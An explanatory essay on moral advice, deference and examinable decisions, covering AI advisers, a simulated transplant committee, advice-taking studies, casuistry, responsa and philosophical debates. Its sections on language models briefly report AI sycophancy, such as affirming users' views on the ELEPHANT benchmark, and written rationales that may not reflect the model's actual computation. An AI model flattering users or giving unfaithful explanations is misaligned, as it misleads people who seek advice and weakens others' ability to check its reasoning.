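# Moral advice from humans and AI, and whether society can examine moral decisions

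## What is moral advice, and what does it mean to examine a moral decision?

Moral advice is a recommendation about what someone ought to do, which they are free to accept or reject. Parents give it to children, friends to each other, and ethics committees to hospitals. People look for it mostly when their ordinary rules fail. *Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda, 2023) lists the usual occasions: two rules collide, a situation is so new that no rule clearly applies, or the person is too involved to trust their own judgement.

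In the last few years, many people have begun to ask AI systems such questions too. Some of the questions are small. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* gives the examples of whether to tell a friend that their boyfriend is cheating and whether to step in when someone tells an off-colour joke. An AI adviser is an AI system that someone asks what they ought to do. Today it is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model.

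### Two cases

A woman's father is eighty-four and lives alone. He has fallen twice this winter and once left the gas on. He has told her, clearly and more than once, that he wants to stay in his own house until he dies. A care home has offered him a room, and she has until the end of the month to answer. She asks her priest and a friend who went through the same thing with her own mother. She also describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what she should do.

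A hospital committee has five patients who need a treatment but only enough of it for two. It consults an AI system, which ranks the patients. The patients have never met the committee and did not choose the system.

Something close to the hospital case already exists in simulation. *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes how researchers at UHN, a Toronto hospital network, built an artificial selection committee for liver transplants out of language-model agents. One agent played the transplant surgeon, and others played the liver specialist, the cardiologist and the social worker. The researchers tested the committee with registry data on about 8,400 people from 2004 to 2023, and added simulated patients whose medical conditions ruled out a transplant. The committee correctly identified the patients who should not receive a transplant 98% of the time.

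### Advice, information, testimony, command and persuasion

Much of what the daughter hears is factual information, such as which homes have a vacancy and how many staff work there at night, which bears on her decision without recommending anything. The output of the Toronto system is largely information too, since its task was to judge whether a transplant would improve survival at six months or a year, and the registry can confirm or refute such a forecast. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) gave language models a different task, which was to choose one kidney candidate from a list or rank all of them. It stresses that such choices have no clear ground truth to score them against. Moving from a forecast to a choice requires a moral premise that is easy to overlook, for instance that a treatment should go to whoever will gain the most years from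 it.

Moral testimony is a statement that something is right or wrong, offered for the hearer to believe on the speaker's word. The priest gives it if he tells the daughter only that "it would be wrong to move him." Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a statement like this, with no reasons attached, pure moral testimony. A speaker gives testimony to influence what the hearer believes, and advice to influence what the hearer decides to do. The wording often doesn't show which one the speaker is giving. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, uses the example "The exam will be difficult." A teacher who says this only to report a fact gives testimony, a teacher who says it to get the students working gives advice, and one utterance can do both.

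Writers disagree about how much an adviser must steer the other person. Kim reports that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz took advising to be mainly conveying information, while Eric Wiland holds that a true adviser must intend to direct the other person towards an act. Kim takes a looser view and treats advising as an invitation to deliberate. She compares an adviser to a guide in an art gallery, whom visitors may follow or leave as they please. Rodríguez-López and Rueda also define advice broadly, including remarks like "if you hesitate between these options, consider this". In this broad sense, the friend who says only "think about what his days would be like there" has given moral advice.

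Commands and advice can both take the form "do this", but they work differently. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes defined a command in *Leviathan* as an instruction that rests only on the will of the person who gives it. Counsel, his word for advice, comes with reasons based on the good of the person who receives it, so nobody can be obliged to follow it. Kim illustrates the difference with a police officer, who expects immediate compliance, and a lawyer, whose client may ignore her. In the hospital example, the ranking is advice as long as the committee may overrule it, but it becomes a command if a hospital rule requires the committee to follow it.

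Moral advice differs from Hobbes's definition in one respect, because it need not serve the hearer's interests or goals. A moral adviser may tell someone who asks how to lie convincingly that they should not lie, and the priest can advise the daughter to choose the option that requires the greatest sacrifice from her. Kim therefore describes moral advice as guidance for the hearer's sake and for morality's sake.

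To persuade is to try to get the hearer to agree. Hobbes called it exhortation, meaning counsel that the speaker presses vehemently, with metaphors and appeals to passion instead of strict reasoning. He suspected that it mostly served the speaker. Kim allows that an adviser may try to persuade but thinks that advising does not require it. *Philosophical Advice*, a paper on the duties of philosophers who publish practical recommendations, instead makes securing acceptance the defining aim of advice. On that definition, a friend who lays out both sides and doesn't mind what the daughter decides is not advising her.

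Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, draws the boundary of advice differently. He describes advising as thinking through a problem together as though it were shared, while the problem and the decision remain with the person who asked. In his example, Hannah is advising Tariq when she draws up a marathon plan for him, but she is no longer advising when she starts ringing him at dawn and dropping off his meals, because she then acts as if they had made a joint decision. By the same standard, the daughter's friend has stopped advising once she pays the deposit on the room.

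### Deference and understanding

Suppose the daughter and her brother both conclude that their father should stay in his house for now. The brother thinks so because the priest does, and he can give no other reason. The daughter also spoke to the priest, but she can explain that her father understands the risk, that it falls mainly on him, and that a carer in the mornings would remove much of it.

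The brother shows moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without seeing the reasons for it oneself. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, adds that whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains the belief. The daughter may well have got the idea from the priest, but if she now holds it for her own reasons, she is no longer deferring. Howell also distinguishes deference in belief from deference in action. A man can wear whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about it, and the brother could likewise go along with the priest without believing him.

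Howell points out that a person can defer to a priest about different things. The daughter might rely on him for facts, because he has visited care homes for thirty years and knows how people settle in them. Or she might already believe that she must honour her father's wishes and keep him safe, and want the priest to weigh these values for her. Howell likens a priest in this role to a calculator that runs on the believer's own values. The daughter may or may not know which of her values he weighed. She might also take from him a value she never held before. Howell finds relying on the priest for facts unproblematic and adopting a wholly new value the most troubling, though philosophers dispute whether deference is a fault at all.

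The daughter has what her brother lacks, moral understanding: she grasps why the act is right or wrong, well enough to explain it and to judge similar cases. Hills breaks this down into six abilities. A person who understands why something is right can:

- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- draw the conclusion when given the reasons
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, from its somewhat different reasons
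- supply the right reasons when given the conclusion
- supply the right reasons for the conclusion in a similar case

Much of the difference between the daughter and her brother shows in similar cases. A neighbour's father also falls and wants to stay at home, but he has dementia and no longer knows what a lit gas ring is. The daughter can see that her argument doesn't apply to him, because it depended on her father understanding the risk. Her brother has to ask the priest again. Hills adds that nobody can understand why a false moral claim is true, so a fluent defence of a wrong answer does not count as understanding.

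*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defines moral understanding simply as the ability to know right from wrong. It objects that Hills's list is too narrow and leaves no room for the importance of first-hand experience. An experienced nurse who can tell at once what a dying patient is owed, but cannot put it into words, might have moral understanding under this definition but not under Hills's.

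### How a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It cuts the daughter's question into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these through many layers of arithmetic, each of which refines the result of the layer before. The calculation ends in a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training set the billions of numbers that govern the arithmetic, first by making the model predict huge quantities of text and then by rewarding the kinds of answer its developers wanted. No programmer wrote down how much an old man's wishes weigh against his safety. Researchers can record every step of the calculation, but they struggle to say what the steps mean. A single neuron, or unit of the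 network, typically responds to many unrelated things, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes individual neurons as poor units of interpretation. Most methods for tracing the computation behind an output explain one token at a time, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), whereas a page of advice runs to hundreds of tokens. Most detailed analyses concern small models or narrow tasks, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between these and an explanation of how the most advanced systems reason.

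An adviser is opaque when the people relying on it cannot follow how it gets from question to answer. This is a practical problem for researchers, who often cannot explain why a model behaves differently when a prompt is reworded (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026). The daughter cannot look inside the priest's head either, but she can ask both the priest and the chatbot for reasons, and both will supply some. An explanation is faithful if it names the considerations that actually produced the answer. For machines, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) frames the test as whether the written rationale reflects the computation behind the answer. How often human or AI advisers give faithful explanations is an empirical question.

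### Checking the verdict, the reasons and the adviser

A person can examine a moral decision by checking the verdict, the reasons or the adviser, but success at one of these checks does not guarantee success at the others.

Checking the verdict means asking whether the answer is right, regardless of how the adviser reached it. The hospital can check a survival forecast by waiting a year and counting how many patients are still alive, but no later event will show in the same way that the right two patients got the treatment. The committee can still ask other advisers, put the same case to the system in different words, or see how the system ranks patients in cases where nearly everyone agrees.

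Checking the reasons means asking whether the stated facts are true, whether they support the conclusion, and whether something important is missing. Hobbes preferred hearing counsellors one at a time to hearing them in an assembly, because a listener can then interrupt and object. The daughter can do this with a chatbot as often as she likes, but the argument she is testing may have played no part in producing the answer. For example, a system might put the right patient first because of her postcode. Faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer, therefore has to be checked separately.

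Checking an adviser means examining its competence and its interests. Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor was that his ends should not conflict with those of the person he counsels, and he also required long experience in the business at hand. But experience does not guarantee better advice. Scientific American describes experiments with a word-search game in which players coached by top scorers did no better than those coached by low scorers. A track record would help, but Howell notes that anyone able to recognise correct moral answers may not need an adviser. He suggests testing the adviser on questions one can judge, then trusting it on others. Extending trust in this way is risky with AI systems. According to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, even developers often find it difficult to predict how general-purpose models will behave, and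 benchmark scores alone do not reliably show how useful the models are in the real world.

Such a check should look for sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to approve of what the person asking has done or already thinks. Friends have this fault too. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a benchmark called ELEPHANT, on which language models tended to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. If the father gave his own version of the story, he might also get a sympathetic answer.

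A moral decision is examinable if others can inspect, test and challenge its facts, its reasons and the alternatives to it. This is possible even when an adviser is opaque. If a committee treats an opaque AI ranking as a suggestion, works out its own reasons and records the options it rejected, patients have something to challenge. Decisions made without AI can also fail this test, as when a committee of doctors votes in private and keeps no minutes, which leaves patients with nothing to challenge.

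### Relying on guidance and deciding for others

Legitimacy has two meanings here. Guidance is legitimate if a person can properly rely on it, and power over others is legitimate if whoever holds it exercises it rightfully. The daughter could have very good reasons to trust the chatbot's judgement and still have no right to act on it over her father's objection. Her case is less private than it first appears, because her father would have to move. A hospital committee could have the right to allocate the treatment but rely on a ranking that no sensible person would trust.

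The use of power over others is subject to the publicity requirement, the principle that the rules and powers people live under must be openly justifiable to them. If a patient asks why he was ranked fourth, the committee does not justify the ranking by replying that the system put him there, or that a senior consultant had a feeling about it.

It also matters who is answerable for a decision, meaning whom others can ask for reasons, blame, and require to put things right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct, and observes that people live with the effects of their moral decisions in a way that a language model does not. Hobbes argued that whoever asks for counsel becomes its author and cannot justly punish the counsellor for it. *Philosophical Advice* places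 more responsibility on advisers, and rejects the excuse that the advice would have made no difference anyway. Divya Sharma, one of the liver study's senior authors, says in York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* that final responsibility must always remain with the transplant team. A surgeon who accepts an AI system's ranking on those terms is answerable for a choice she may be unable to give reasons for.

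## How do people give and take moral advice among themselves?

People mostly ask each other for moral advice about someone they know. The largest public collection of such questions is the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users describe something they did, or are about to do, and strangers reply with a verdict and their reasons. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 of these posts and about 11 million comments. They drew up a catalogue of 29 types of dilemma, which took human coders more than 1,300 hours. They then trained a program on 5,090 hand-labelled posts and used it to label the rest. One post could fall under several types.

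Posts most often involved doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of (44.2%), while 24.0% involved failing to do what the other person wanted. Many users also worried that they had overreacted (35.7%) or hurt someone by accident (22.9%), and some asked whether a feeling they had never told anyone about was wrong (12.7%). Family was the most common setting (21% of situations), ahead of the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%).

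The daughter with the eighty-four-year-old father could appear under either of the two relationship types. If she moves him to the care home against his wishes, she does something he disapproves of. If he asks her to move in with him and she says no, she fails to do what he wants. Commenters ruled against the person who posted in 32.7% of verdicts on unwelcome acts but only 23.6% of verdicts on refusals, the lowest rate of all 29 types. The average was 31%. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people may worry more than they need to about saying no to those close to them. Commenters were hardest on cheating (45.3%) and deliberate dishonesty (43.2%), which they judged more harshly than intentional harm (39.2%).

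Reddit's users are young, so the researchers also asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe a time when they worried that they were in the wrong. Accidental harm was the most common type in their answers, but the next three all concerned relationships, and the frequencies of the 29 types correlated strongly with those on Reddit (r = 0.73). A more important limitation for the study of advice is that most posts ask about something the user has already done, and a verdict on a past act is closer to moral testimony than to advice. Commenters also hear only the user's side of the story.

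### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually measure advice-taking with a task called the judge–advisor system. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the number of coins in a jar, then sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

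Suppose a woman guesses 20 coins, her adviser says 80, and she settles on 35. She has moved 15 of the 60 coins between her guess and the advice, so the weight of the advice is 15/60 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. If her adviser also says 20, the formula would divide by zero, so it can't be used to measure the effect of an adviser who agrees with her.

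If two people are about equally good at the task and make their errors independently, giving the advice a weight of 0.5 is a sensible default, because averaging cancels some of the error. If the jar holds 60 coins, the average of 20 and 80 misses by only 10, while the woman's final answer misses by 25. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found across several experiments that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they call egocentric discounting. The typical weight is around 0.3. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but can only guess at the adviser's.

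*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants to find out what makes people give advice more weight. It considered age, gender, culture and whether the question had a single correct answer. Only information suggesting that the advice was good, such as a description of the adviser as an expert, predicted how much weight people gave it independently of the other factors. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

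Discounting advice costs participants money in these experiments, but it isn't necessarily foolish elsewhere. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where trusting too much can do serious harm. A stranger's guess about coins is probably honest, but a cousin who recommends selling the family house may want a share of the money.

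We can learn little about moral advice from these results. Participants usually estimate calories, historical dates or distances between cities, and most of the research comes from Western countries, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*. Researchers could instead ask the daughter to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to move her father, tell her the priest's rating, and ask again. If she went from 20 to 35 after hearing 80, her weight of advice would again be 0.25. But the argument for averaging depends on errors that scatter around a correct value, and no one can measure how wrong the move would be. The experiment could therefore show that she discounts the priest's view, but not that she discounts it too much.

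It would also be odd for the priest to give her a number without a reason. Yet reasons may matter less to people than one would expect. In the experiment in *Justification optional*, participants who believed their moral adviser was human accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them.

### Unease about taking someone's word

Philosophers often start from the intuition that something is wrong with believing a moral claim just because somebody said so. Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, tested whether other people share this intuition. He randomly assigned 301 participants to questions about whether an act is immoral, a painting is beautiful, or a painting is large. Each participant imagined relying solely on a friend's word, and separately on first-hand experience. For each case, they rated whether this was a legitimate way to form an opinion and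 whether it gave them knowledge, on scales from −100 to 100.

Participants distinguished moral claims from factual ones. Relying on a friend about whether an act is immoral scored −32 for legitimacy and −22 for knowledge, while relying on a friend about the size of a painting scored −1 for legitimacy and +47 for knowledge. First-hand experience of the immoral act scored +31 for legitimacy and +37 for knowledge, so the low scores for relying on a friend didn't come from a general doubt that anyone can know whether an act is immoral.

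Andow also asked how often people disagree about such matters, and how often they lie or pretend to be good judges of them. Participants thought both were more common in morality than in judgements of size. Perceived disagreement accounted for about 36% of the gap in legitimacy and perceived deception for about 35%, although these shares overlap, so they cannot be added. Part of the unease therefore seems to be ordinary caution about unreliable speakers. Neither explained the gap in knowledge. The questions described only "a particular action" without saying what it was, whereas real advice nearly always comes with details of the situation.

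Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested a different explanation, that moral deference looks like a failure to be true to oneself. Her 451 participants read about Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. In one version, Eleanor becomes a vegetarian because she believes the friend; in the other, she does so after thinking it through and reaching the same conclusion herself. On a five-point scale, participants felt less positive about Eleanor when she deferred (2.86 against 3.60) and were much less inclined to say that she was being true to herself (2.50 against 3.82). A statistical analysis suggested that participants felt less positive about her partly because they saw her as less true to herself.

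In a second study, with about 900 people, Brick added a version in which the friend tells Eleanor how to cook meat. Participants' feelings about her averaged 4.94 out of 7 whether she took the tip on trust or looked into it. In the moral version, deferring again lowered the average, from 4.81 to 4.11.

The disapproval was mild, with the Eleanor who deferred rated close to the neutral midpoint on both scales. Participants minded that she stopped thinking after consulting a friend. They had no apparent objection to the consulting itself, since she does that in every version. Brick draws cautious conclusions, because participants may simply have suspected Eleanor of trying to impress her friend, and one story about meat can't represent every moral question. How people feel about deference also doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

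### Casuistry and probabilism

Some institutions have given moral advice for centuries, and each has had to decide what to do when its experts disagree. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required Catholics to confess at least once a year. Priests then had to judge many kinds of problems, such as whether a merchant could charge more for selling on credit, and theologians wrote manuals to help them. The theologians developed a method called casuistry, which starts from a case with a clear answer and changes the circumstances to see when the answer changes. For example, a man should return a borrowed sword, but not if its owner has since gone mad and is threatening to kill someone. The casuist then asks whether the man should return it if the owner is merely angry, or drunk.

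The manuals often contradicted each other. In 1577 the Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina proposed that in such cases a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. This rule later became known as probabilism. An opinion was called "probable" if good arguments or recognised authorities supported it. For example, if most theologians said a farmer must repay a debt today, but a few serious ones argued that he could wait until after the harvest, probabilism allowed him to wait.

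Defenders of the rule reasoned that a doubtful law does not bind. The rule also protected people from their advisers, because a strict confessor could not impose his own view on a penitent who had a respectable opinion on his side. It had limits, especially where a mistake would harm someone else. For example, a hunter who can't tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a man may not shoot, even if he has a good argument that it is a deer.

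Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657. His narrator questions a friendly Jesuit, who explains that a single serious author can make an opinion probable, and that a confessor must absolve a penitent who acts on such an opinion even if the confessor thinks it false. Pascal implied that with enough authors in print, people could find permission for nearly anything. He also accused the Jesuits of what amounts to institutional sycophancy, supplying strict confessors to the few who wanted them and lenient ones to everyone else.

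Pascal's objection is much stronger against permission by authority than against permission by argument, because a farmer who only has to name an authority for waiting doesn't have to expose an argument to criticism. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin argued that casuistry was a sound method that Pascal had discredited by attacking its misuse. Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions in 1679, but the Church never condemned probabilism itself. Anyone could criticise the manuals, as Pascal did, but the advice a priest gave in the confessional stayed secret.

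### Rabbinic responsa

Rabbinic advice has left a much fuller record. For more than a thousand years, individuals, communities and local rabbis have sent questions to leading rabbis, who reply in writing. A reply, called a responsum, usually states the question, discusses the Talmud, legal codes and earlier responsa, and gives a ruling. Other rabbis can then cite the ruling, limit it to the circumstances of the original case, or argue that it is mistaken.

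In the 1970s, Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg in Jerusalem permitted abortion as late as the seventh month of pregnancy when the fetus had Tay–Sachs disease, which kills children in their first years. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein in New York published a responsum, a written answer to a question of Jewish law, that forbade such abortions and disputed Waldenberg's reading of the sources. Waldenberg published a reply. A couple in this situation cannot follow both rulings, but their own rabbi can compare the published arguments, and so can a critic fifty years later.

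The tradition also limits shopping around for a preferred answer. Under a Talmudic rule, someone told by one sage that something is forbidden should not ask another to permit it, though later authorities relaxed this for people who tell the second rabbi what the first one said. Rabbis can leave their own disagreements unresolved. In December 2006 the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved one responsum that opened the way to ordaining gay and lesbian rabbis and another that upheld the traditional prohibition. Each received thirteen votes on a committee of twenty-five, so at least one member must have considered both acceptable. The weakness of responsa is that following the argument takes years of study, so other scholars can challenge the reasons far more easily than the person who asked can.

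### Newspaper columns

In London in the 1690s, John Dunton's *Athenian Mercury* printed readers' questions, many about courtship and conscience, with answers from a supposed society of experts. *The New York Times Magazine* has run a column called The Ethicist since 1999, and researchers now use it as a benchmark for moral advice from AI. The columnist publishes a letter, a verdict and the reasons for it, written so that any reader can follow and dispute them. For part of 2015, the magazine ran the column as a conversation among several writers, so readers could see the advisers disagree.

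But the columnist knows only what is in the letter. If the daughter wrote in, her brother couldn't add that she has wanted to sell the house for years. The columnist also writes for many readers who don't have her problem, so an interesting column may not give her the most useful answer. Advice columns also have no system of precedent. A columnist may take a different position next year without saying so, whereas a rabbi who departs from a well-known responsum has to explain why.

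### Ethics consultation in hospitals

A hospital ethics consultant can hear from everyone involved. Suppose a woman is unconscious on a ventilator. Her son wants the doctors to continue, but her daughter says their mother would have hated this. A nurse asks for a consultation. The consultant, or a small team, reads the medical record, talks to the doctors and both children, and tries to find out what the mother said and what the treatment can still achieve. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities recommends that consultants help the parties agree on an option that is within the law and accepted ethical standards, without imposing their own moral views. The consultant usually records the recommendation and the reasons for it in the patient's file, and the doctors and family can reject it.

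Schneiderman and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting*, randomly assigned 551 intensive-care patients in seven American hospitals, all with conflicts over treatment, to an offer of ethics consultation or to usual care. Overall mortality was about the same. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group spent fewer days there and fewer days on a ventilator. About 87% of the staff, patients and relatives who answered questions about the consultations found them helpful. The trial shows that the advice affected treatment, but it can't show that the recommendations were morally right. Shorter treatment is a success only if longer treatment would not have helped the patient.

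### Good and bad advisers

Together, these studies give some idea of what to look for in a moral adviser, though none set out to compare good advisers with bad ones. A good adviser knows the person or makes an effort to learn about them. Most everyday dilemmas are about what two people owe each other, and a short letter leaves much of that out. The daughter's friend may know that she hasn't slept properly since the first fall, and that her brother lives ten minutes away and has never offered to help. The friend's experience with her own mother may also be more useful than it seems. In a speed-dating study described in Scientific American, students predicted their own experience better from another student's account than from a factual profile of the person they were about to meet.

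Candour is harder to find, because people have reasons to avoid it. The Reddit posts in which someone had passed judgement on another person drew condemnation in 42.7% of verdicts, more than posts about intentional harm. A friend who says "I think you want him in the home because you're tired" takes a risk that a flatterer avoids. Candour also includes admitting doubt, but advisers have a reason to hide it. According to *Trust is a two-way street*, people take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, so an adviser can gain influence by sounding certain.

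A stake in the outcome can make an adviser better or worse. The brother has one if he expects to inherit the house, which is a reason to discount his advice. The friend has a different kind, since she will lose the daughter's trust if she advises carelessly, and other people may blame her too. Hanson, Starr and colleagues studied how 555 people judge human and robot advisers, and found that the participants blamed advisers much as if the advisers had made the decision themselves. They evidently didn't share Hobbes's view that responsibility passes to the person who asked for the advice.

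It also helps if people can return to the adviser later. Advisers have more reason to worry about their reputation when people can find them again, and much moral advice needs revising. If the father stays at home and falls a third time in March, the daughter can tell the priest what happened and ask whether he still thinks the same, whereas a columnist will probably never hear about the fall.

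## Is it wrong to hold a moral view on someone else's word?

Nobody would criticise a traveller for believing a stranger who tells her when the next train leaves, but many people would find it odd if she believed that eating meat is wrong simply because he said so. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry of deference. Andow's participants, who gave low ratings to relying on a friend's word about moral questions, seem to have felt it too.

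The supposed fault is narrow. Hills points out that nobody objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, although the answer bears on whether to eat them. Nor does anybody object to thinking over a friend's moral advice and then accepting it. Howell claims that something is wrong with moral deference that isn't generally wrong with other deference, though he doesn't claim that people who defer would have done better to refuse. He finds the same oddity when people defer to their own past selves. If a man with amnesia learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But if he learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him to readopt that belief for that reason alone.

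How long the deference lasts also matters. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, imagines learning about arctic foxes from another person. Twenty years later, it would be fine to cite that person as one's only source on how far the foxes range, but disappointing to have no better reason for believing that people shouldn't hunt them to extinction. Knutzen concludes that keeping a moral belief on someone's word is generally worse than forming it that way. On this view, the brother who thinks their father should stay in his house because the priest thinks so has done little wrong this week, but he will look worse if he still has no other reason to give in ten years.

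### Google Morals

Howell gets around New York with Google Maps and sees nothing wrong with depending on it. He imagines a similar app, Google Morals, which answers any moral question. A man who can't decide whether the pleasure of eating a steak justifies the animal's suffering asks the app and believes its answer. Howell thinks something is wrong with this, even if the app is reliable and the man knows it.

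If we assume the app is reliable, most of the everyday reasons for distrusting a moral adviser no longer apply. The app doesn't lie, and it has no stake in what the man eats. He also doesn't have to work out who the moral experts are, a problem raised by the philosopher Sarah McGrath.

Howell argues that such reasons could not explain the asymmetry anyway. High stakes don't explain it, because some moral questions are trivial, such as whether it is wrong to burp at the table, and some factual ones are grave, such as whether the rivets in an aeroplane wing will hold. Disagreement doesn't explain it either. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet a man who had to look that up would seem more troubling than one who looked up a disputed question. The fear of being deceived doesn't explain it, because even if a future brain scanner could reveal what an adviser sincerely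 believed, adopting that belief would still seem strange.

Another philosopher, Mark Heller, suggested to Howell that the unease comes from the onlookers. They know that people disagree about morality and that they couldn't pick out an expert, so they feel uneasy on behalf of someone who happens to have found one. Howell replies that the unease remains even when we stipulate that the adviser is an expert. This reply assumes that readers can imagine a perfectly reliable moral adviser and set aside their ordinary doubts, which may be hard.

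The thought experiment leaves open whether a person who has the right answer, from a source he has good reason to trust, still lacks something he ought to have or breaks some rule. Either way, it gives no reason to trust any actual adviser, because Howell assumes that the app is reliable, and nobody has established that about a priest or a chatbot.

### Hills: right answers without understanding

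Hills thinks the man with the app lacks moral understanding. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A person who accepts a moral claim purely on an adviser's word may come to know that it is true, but does not come to understand why.
2. Without that understanding, a person who acts on the claim is not acting for the reasons that make the act right.
3. Acting rightly for the right reasons is a moral ideal, and a virtuous person usually does so.
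4. People therefore have reason not to settle for an adviser's word.

Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and held that only the first man's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who means well but gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. She says his action is right but lacks moral worth, because he didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right. The brother is in the same position. Suppose that keeping the father at home is right because the father understands the danger and has chosen to live with it. The brother supports the right decision with good intentions, but those facts play no part in his choice.

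Deference plausibly can't give understanding when the adviser offers only a verdict. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, which people develop by practising. They can't learn to swim, for example, by listening to a description of swimming. But the brother can ask the priest to explain himself. In direct reply to arguments like Hills's, *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. Practice can also begin with deference. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) compares moral judgement to reading X-rays, where a trainee who asks her supervisor about the difficult images gradually learns to read them herself.

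Philosophers also dispute whether someone who defers can act for the right reasons. Howell imagines Sally and Bobby, who both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally does it because lying is wrong, even though she learned that from the priest. The brother could likewise keep his father at home because it is right, and not because the priest recommended it. On Hills's account this is still not enough, because he would have to act on what makes it right, which is his father's informed wish. Both descriptions of the brother seem accurate, and the argument is over how much credit he deserves.

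Even if deference does deprive an act of moral worth, it doesn't follow that people shouldn't defer. Hills largely concedes this. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine and stop, but someone who can't stop after one glass would be unwise to copy her. In the same way, Hills says, some people should develop their moral understanding by using it, while others would do better to find a good adviser and follow their advice. She concludes that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, adds that ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't necessarily improve anyone's understanding. If the brother forgot what the priest told him, he would lose a true belief and understand no more than before.

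### Sreenivasan: when understanding is out of reach

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that there is nothing at all wrong with accepting good moral advice. In his example, a man's cousin is coming to town for a job interview and can't afford a hotel. The man has a baby and a tiny flat. He could put his cousin on the floor, pay for a hotel, which would be a strain, or ask a friend with more room. He doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity. She tells him that paying would be excessive, and that he can offer the friend's couch, and his own floor too so that his cousin doesn't feel unwelcome. The man still can't see why this is generous enough, but he takes her word for it.

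Suppose he has already tried to understand and failed. He can now defer to Gina, guess, or do nothing, but none of these will give him understanding. The value of understanding therefore gives him no reason to choose one over another. Sreenivasan stresses that this conclusion doesn't depend on the right answer mattering more than understanding, because understanding isn't available.

In another version, the man could work out the answer himself, and doing so would be best. According to Sreenivasan, if the man asks Gina instead, his mistake is deciding not to think. He would have made the same mistake by guessing, so it isn't specific to deference.

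The brother in the care-home case is probably in the second situation, since his sister could explain her reasons to him in ten minutes. Sreenivasan's argument implies that he is at fault for not asking her, just as he would be if he tossed a coin, so the fault would not be deference itself. But people rarely toss coins over moral questions, and an adviser who is always available makes it much easier not to think. Someone worried about the brother's habits could accept the argument and still want him to consult the priest less often.

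Sreenivasan's example also shows that a moral expert's knowledge can be narrow. Gina knows about generosity, but Sreenivasan doesn't assume that she is equally good at judging loyalty or justice, or at weighing them against each other. The priest may be a good judge of what respect for a parent requires without being a good judge of what to do overall. The brother could defer to the priest on that question and use his own judgement for the rest.

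### Hopkins: a rule against using moral testimony

In *What is Wrong with Moral Testimony?* (2007), the philosopher Robert Hopkins accepts that testimony can make moral knowledge available, but argues that people aren't permitted to use it. He thinks a person has the right to a moral belief only if they grasp its moral grounds themselves, and he regards this as a moral requirement rather than a rule about evidence. Similarly, a juror who reads a reliable newspaper report that the judge has excluded may learn something true about the defendant, but she isn't allowed to base her verdict on it.

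On Hopkins's argument, the priest's word could give the brother knowledge that his father should stay at home. But the brother would still have no right to this belief, even if the priest is correct, because he doesn't grasp the grounds for it. Hopkins therefore objects to the belief itself, whereas Hills thinks the brother's action lacks something.

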